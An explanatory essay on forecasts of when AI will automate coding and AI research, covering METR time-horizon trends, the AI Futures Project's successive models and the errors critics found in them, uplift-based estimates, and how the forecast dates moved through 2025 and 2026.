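Naam's critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead. Nobody can test this without comparable data, and Naam criticises Anthropic for publishing less than OpenAI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI does, how they divide their computing power and how well people oversee AI agents. It includes a first set of Anthropic's own figures.

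Naam is right that a one-week horizon on METR's tasks doesn't mean a company can hand an agent a week of ordinary work. The evidence that progress is slow is weaker. If the rise from 23% to 46% took seven months, the same success curve implies that OpenAI's 50% horizon doubled about every four months, close to METR's rate. Agents may be getting better at tasks they sometimes fail without becoming reliable enough to lengthen the 80% horizon much. If the gap between 2.3 and 40 hours stays constant, it amounts to about four doublings, or a delay of about 15 months at METR's pace. A company that needs 80% reliability might have to wait much longer.

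### Choosing what to research

Most of these figures measure how well AI carries out work that people have already chosen. Choosing the work is harder to train for, because it can take a long time to find out whether a new research direction was a good one. The evaluations that models designed for METR were weak, which suggests that models are worse at this skill than at coding. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and that he thinks researchers need to do much more work to fully understand the problem.

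In the outer loop, agents that run more experiments but choose them badly will waste computing power that researchers could have used for better ideas.

One way to measure a model's skill at AI research is to ask it to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that it has never seen. Experiments can then score the method by how much it helps. But a low score from a single agent can understate how useful AI is. The human method was picked after the fact because it worked, and many other researchers presumably tried ideas that failed. A company could likewise run thousands of agents and keep only the best result, if it had enough computing power to test all their ideas.

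## How do forecasting models arrive at a date for superhuman coding, and why has it moved?

The models extend a trend in AI's abilities until it reaches the level the forecaster thinks superhuman coding requires. They also account for AI speeding up its own development. The best-documented models come from the AI Futures Project. It moved its dates later during 2025, mostly because it found errors and omissions in its first model. It moved them earlier during 2026, mostly because AI improved faster than it had expected.

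The group also changed which milestone it forecast, so not all of its dates are comparable. It began with the superhuman coder (SC), switched to the automated coder (AC), which is easier to reach, and in November 2026 focused on the superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

### Extending the time-horizon trend

Lifland and Jurkovic published two forecasting methods in April 2025. The simpler one starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes on METR's tasks. They estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.5 months, a compromise between the seven-month doubling time since 2019 and the faster growth since 2024. They then extended this trend until it reached the horizon they thought a superhuman coder would need, which Jurkovic put at six weeks of work and Lifland at ten years.

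A 15-minute horizon must double about ten times to reach six working weeks (240 hours) and about 16 times to reach ten working years (20,000 hours). If it doubled steadily every 4.5 months from March 2025, it would reach six weeks in late 2028 and ten years in April 2031.

The model then adjusts these dates. It adds about four months because a superhuman coder (SC) must also be much faster and cheaper than people, and subtracts about one because companies' internal models are better than their public ones. It also accounts for AI speeding up research before the SC arrives. Each forecaster gave a 40% or 45% chance that doublings would get faster even without AI's help. With these adjustments, both forecasters' medians were in 2027, although their thresholds differed by a factor of more than 80.

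### From a benchmark to the whole job

Lifland put more weight on the second method, which starts with RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research-engineering tasks. The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores so far, assuming scores would level off at about 2. The curve reached 1.5, their estimate of the best human's level, in 2026. They used the curve only as a guide. Lifland and three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave an 80% interval from September 2025 to January 2031.

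An AI that does well on RE-Bench could still be bad at an engineer's job, so the method then adds time for each remaining gap. The table gives the median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| What the AI must learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete month-long projects 80% of the time, given clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Work in codebases of more than half a million lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
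| Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handle several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Do the AI company's actual projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Reach an SC's speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Overcome anything the list leaves out | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

FutureSearch expected AI to master month-long projects sooner than Lifland and Jurkovic did. It disagreed with them most about work without tests, which it thought AI would take three times as long to master as Lifland estimated and six times as long as Jurkovic estimated. Its forecasters argued that an engineer has to balance the unclear and changing wishes of dozens of people, and they doubted that AI would soon plan as well as a human without easily obtained feedback. The evidence from 2026 supports their concern, since AI has improved much more clearly on work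 that a program can check.

The model assumes that AI will speed up progress, so it doesn't just add these months to the RE-Bench date. Lifland guessed that an SC would make software progress 8.5 times as fast. Because software accounts for only half of progress in the model, overall progress would be 4.75 times as fast. The last few gaps would therefore take far less time than the table shows.

| Median forecast for SC, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
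|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the time-horizon trend | 2027 | 2027 | None |
| RE-Bench and the remaining gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| 80% interval for the overall judgement | 2026 to after 2050 | 2026 to 2040 | 2027 to after 2050 |

Every forecaster's overall date is later than the model's. Lifland, for example, allowed for the possibility that the model contained a conceptual mistake or left out something important, and both turned out to be true.

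### When each doubling is faster than the last

Growth is faster than exponential if the doubling time keeps shrinking. In the accelerating version of the 2025 model, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The second takes 4.05 months, the third takes 3.65, and so on. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months

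On this assumption, the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. The table shows how the dates depend on how quickly the doubling time shortens. It leaves out the adjustments for speed, cost and AI's help with research.

| Each doubling takes | Horizon of six weeks | Horizon of ten years | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same time | Late 2028 | April 2031 | Never |
| 5% less | March 2028 | June 2029 | September 2032 |
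| 10% less | August 2027 | April 2028 | December 2028 |
| 15% less | March 2027 | July 2027 | September 2027 |

If doublings take a constant amount of time, requiring an SC to have a horizon of ten years rather than six weeks moves the forecast date back by more than two years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the difference is only eight months. A forecast that assumes acceleration is therefore less sensitive to the choice of threshold, but it depends on getting the acceleration right.

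We can't yet tell much from the data about which curve is more accurate. In May 2026, fourteen months after the starting date, the steady curve gives an 80% horizon of 2.2 hours and the accelerating curve gives 2.9. METR's figure for Anthropic's Mythos preview that month was 3.1 hours. This is closer to the accelerating curve, but METR had changed its tasks since the starting date, and a single good model can easily be that far above a trend. By December 2028, the steady curve gives a horizon of about six weeks, while the accelerating curve gives an infinite one.

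### titotal's criticism

In June 2025, a forum user called titotal published a long critique of both methods. One of the main objections was to the 45-month limit, which depends only on the first doubling time and the rate at which doublings shorten, so the starting horizon makes no difference. If the best AI had a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the formula would still give it an infinite horizon by the end of 2028.

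In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025), Lifland and Kokotajlo argue that the doubling time should depend on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. A horizon of 15 nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below one of 15 minutes. Extending the curve back that far gives a first doubling time of about 16 years. This answers the example, but not the broader complaint that the forecasters had little evidence for this particular curve.

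titotal also thought they had given too much weight to acceleration. Lifland now thinks they gave it too little. One argument is that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have no length at which it started to fail, so its horizon would be infinite. Horizons can't become infinite after a finite amount of progress if they only grow exponentially. The other argument is that long projects mostly test a few general skills, such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. An AI that has these skills for one-month projects may need little more to manage two-month ones.

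The first argument depends on how the time horizon is defined. Lifland measures a task by how long it takes people, so an AI that can do everything people can has an infinite horizon. If tasks were measured by inherent difficulty instead, such as the number of steps, some task would always be too hard for the AI. Even on Lifland's definition, the argument shows only that growth must eventually become faster than exponential. Growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before AI overtakes people, although Lifland thinks such a sudden change is less likely.

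The second argument is more informative about timing. Lifland expects substantial acceleration to begin when horizons are between weeks and months long. But the 2025 model assumed it from horizons of 15 minutes onward, and Lifland acknowledges that the formula is too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones. METR's longest horizons at 50% success are now about a working week, so if Lifland is right, the acceleration should soon become visible.

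titotal was right about another problem. The model used a number called the progress multiplier for how much AI speeds up software research, starting at 1.1 and rising to 8.5 when the SC arrives. Halfway there, the code gave

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

Lifland had meant to apply the formula only to the extra speed, the part above 1:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

The error greatly overstated how much AI would speed up research in the years before a superhuman coder (SC). It also produced absurd multipliers below 1 for past years, which would mean AI had been slowing researchers down. Fixing it moved the median forecast about nine months later.

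Lifland had already made other corrections in May 2025, several after suggestions from Peter Johnson, another critic. The largest correction accounted for the growing difficulty of finding software improvements. Together, the corrections moved the first method's median, with Lifland's settings, from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of an SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

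The forecasters and titotal disagree about what such a large correction implies. titotal thinks people shouldn't base life decisions on models that lack strong theoretical or empirical support. The forecasters reply that people have to make such decisions anyway. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, is implicitly betting on what AI will be able to do by graduation. They think "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Publishing a model also lets critics find its mistakes, as titotal and Johnson did. But readers in April 2025 saw a precise-looking distribution whose median was more than two years too early by the forecasters' own later standards, and few could have checked the code.

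### The AI Futures Model

The group replaced both methods in December 2025. Its new model forecasts "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A training method that gets the same result from half the computing power doubles effective compute.

To forecast AC, the model goes through these steps:

1. It projects how much computing power and how many people the leading AI company will have.
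2. It calculates how quickly they improve the software, given that ideas get harder to find and that researchers need computing power for experiments.
3. It uses the result to project effective compute.
4. It relates effective compute to time horizons, and the forecaster chooses the horizon that corresponds to AC.
5. It increases the company's effective workforce as AI takes over more coding, which speeds up the next round of improvements.

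The computer runs the model thousands of times, each time drawing uncertain numbers, such as the required horizon, from ranges that the forecaster chooses. The median result is the model's forecast date. After AC, the model simulates how quickly AI acquires research taste, which determines when SAR arrives.

With Lifland's middle estimates, the new model put SC in December 2031, about five years later than the January 2027 date from the accelerating version of the old time-horizon method. The AI Futures Project attributes about two years of the difference to a lower estimate of how much AI will help before SC, partly because of the error that titotal found. Slower growth in computing power and staff accounts for about a year, and the need for computing power to run experiments accounts for another. The last year comes from changes to other estimates, including about seven months because 80%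 horizons grew more slowly than the old model predicted. Most of the delay therefore came from changes in the forecasters' reasoning rather than from new events.

The date still depended heavily on whether growth was assumed to accelerate. Kokotajlo's median for AC was late 2029, but it was 2034 with steady exponential growth and the same settings otherwise. With steady growth at the faster pace of recent models, doubling about every four months, it was 2030.

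Several newspapers reported in January 2026 that the forecasters had pushed back their prediction. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), some newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year, 2027, with a new median. Kokotajlo's median for an AI that matches top experts at almost everything had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035. In 2018 Kokotajlo's median was around 2070, and in 2021 Lifland's was 2060, so both had still moved much earlier overall.

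### Replacing time horizons with coding uplift

By August 2026, the forecasters were unhappy with basing the model on time horizons. Nobody knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to AC, and people disagree strongly about how much horizon growth will accelerate. Lifland and colleagues therefore turned to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. Kokotajlo had wanted to use uplift in December but thought there wasn't enough data.

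Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 leaves only the extra speed that comes from AI, which would be zero if AI made no difference. If uplift is *U* today and has to reach *V*, and if the extra speed doubles every *D* months, the time until AC is

*D* × log₂((*V* − 1)/(*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo's middle estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x at AC. The extra speed (the uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts AC in May 2028. These estimates also imply an uplift of 3x in January 2027, 5x in June and 9x in November, which people could check before AC is due.

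The next table changes these inputs.

| Current uplift | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Months until AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | 9 |

The 32x comes from the full model's middle estimate for AC. Using it instead of 20x adds less than four months, so this method depends much less on the threshold than the time-horizon method does. It depends more on the current uplift, which is hard to measure. The 1.04x is the result for new developers in METR's second trial, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower limit. The 4x is the average that Anthropic's staff reported in an April 2026 survey. If the 4x and the 3.5-month doubling time were right, AC would arrive around the beginning of 2027.

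The doubling time also comes from staff reports of their own uplift, which rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The extra speed beyond the normal pace therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because the Mythos preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

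The forecasters acknowledge that staff probably exaggerate, but argue that this doesn't affect the growth rate much unless the exaggeration is increasing. That is true if staff overstate the extra speed by a constant factor, but not if they overstate their total speed by a constant factor, such as the 1.5 from METR's first trial. Dividing the survey results by 1.5 turns 1.25x into 0.83x and 4x into 2.7x. AI would then have been slowing staff down at the start, so the extra speed would have no doubling time. We don't know how Anthropic's staff err, so the 3.5-month estimate could be badly wrong in either direction.

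The full model also includes how much AI speeds up its own development, and it can use company revenue instead of uplift or time horizons. For revenue, the forecasters extend the relationship between AI's abilities and the leading company's sales, then guess the company's revenue when it reaches AC. Lifland and colleagues were encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates, but the same people chose the inputs for each method. They admit they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fit their existing views, although they mostly tried not to look at the results first.

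### How the dates moved

The table lists the forecasters' overall medians for each milestone, including their adjustments to the models. The last entry is a range because the forecasters said only that SAR would probably arrive during 2027.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Forecaster | Date | Main reason for the date or change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SC | Jurkovic | 2028 | Time-horizon trend, RE-Bench and remaining gaps |
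| April 2025 | SC | Lifland | 2030 | The same methods, with more allowance for error |
| April 2025 | SC | FutureSearch | 2033 | Larger gaps between RE-Bench and real work |
| December 2025 | AC | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | New model, with less help from AI before AC |
| December 2025 | AC | Lifland | 2032 | New model, plus possible mistakes and shortages of training data |
| April 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 | Faster growth in horizons, and a lower threshold |
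| April 2026 | AC | Lifland | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in horizons |
| August 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo | November 2027 | Uplift and revenue added to the model |
| August 2026 | AC | Halstead | January 2029 | First published forecast |
| August 2026 | AC | Lifland | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue added to the model |
| August 2026 | SAR | Kokotajlo | End of 2028 | The same model |
| November 2026 | SAR | All the authors | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

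In April 2025, Lifland's date for a superhuman coder (SC) was 2030. By December he was forecasting an automated coder (AC) instead, with a date of 2032. AC is easier to reach than SC, so an equivalent forecast for SC would have been later than 2032, a delay of more than two years.

The April 2026 change was the first that came mainly from new evidence. In December, Kokotajlo had thought growth would more likely than not slow within a year or two. Instead, new models kept up the fast pace, and METR's revised tasks made recent growth look even faster. The AI Futures Project also reports that Kokotajlo was impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to reduce the 80% horizon required for AC from three years to one. This removes log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month doubling time he was then using. A good part of the change therefore still came from a judgement about what AC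 requires.

The August update changed the method more than the dates. Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030, which seemed too confident to Halstead, who lowered it to 60%.

### How accurate was *AI 2027*?

The scenario describes events month by month, so the forecasters can compare its pace with what happened. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says they wrote it because few other scenarios gave a plausible account of AI's development all the way through.

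In April 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, they raised the estimate to about 70% to 90%. They calculated that at 75%, AC would arrive in mid-2027.

The 65% grade averages very different measures. Second Thoughts, an AI newsletter, objected that it mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Revenue had reached 80% of its predicted level. The scenario's side replied that revenue had since risen above the prediction.

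The criticism is a good one, because uplift is closer than a benchmark to what the scenario is about. But part of the shortfall arose because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began, which put the actual starting point further behind. The rise from 65% to the August grade is also hard to interpret, because the forecasters had dropped some old predictions from the comparison, including benchmark predictions for mid-2025 that AI had fallen short of.

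AI then moved ahead of the scenario on the measure that matters most for the rest of it. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a level AI reaches five months later in the scenario. This estimate doesn't replace the August grade, because it covers one measure at one company, and METR's estimate for Anthropic was very uncertain.

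### What the model missed in 2026

The forecasters derived the 1.7x speed-up from METR's estimates of how much Anthropic had accelerated and how much of that was due to AI. Kokotajlo's August settings gave the fastest progress of the three, but even with them the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause in both the model's inputs and its structure, but called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading explanations concerns coding by AIs that are close to AC. Research taste may also be part of the cause. In the model runs that do show a 1.7x speed-up, AI in September 2026 typically has the research taste of a median human researcher, which is better than in most other runs.

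The evidence on taste is mixed. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but in August Halstead mentioned unpublished results in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research problems with checkable answers. Perhaps AI has good taste only where a program can score its choices, as it can in much of coding.

They then used several methods to forecast SAR.

| Method | SAR arrives |
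|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the gain in research speed per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keeping only the model runs with a speed-up of 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |

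The first four assume that growth continues at its recent pace and leave out further speed-ups from automation. The last includes them, which is one reason it gives the earliest date. When the forecasters also limited the runs to those with a speed-up of only 1.2x in May, the date moved later because those runs had slower growth.

Discarding the runs that don't match what happened is a reasonable way to update a forecast if the model is basically right. But here that removes more than 96% of Kokotajlo's runs, and such a poor match may mean that the model has the wrong structure. In that case, the remaining runs may have matched the speed-up by accident and could still be wrong about what comes next.

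The methods are also less independent than they look, since most of them rely on data from Anthropic. If METR overestimated the acceleration or AI's share of it, several of the dates will be too early for the same reason. For example, Tadepalli's lower estimate of AI's share implies a speed-up of at most 1.45x, which would fit the August model much better and give less reason to bring SAR forward by a year.

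In August, Lifland's median for AC was January 2030. By November, Lifland thought that SAR would probably arrive in 2027. An SAR must also qualify as an AC, so Lifland's forecast for AC moved at least two years earlier in less than three months, mostly because of one report.

### If nobody slows down

The forecasts from August and November 2026 assume no deliberate slowdown, but Anthropic has since begun to slow down. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January.

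In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a median estimate that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The effect is probably so small because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, so it can keep finding better training methods during the six weeks and use them when pretraining starts. If the estimate is right, the delay barely affects the forecasts, and a slowdown would have to restrict research as well as training, or involve more companies, to move the dates by much.
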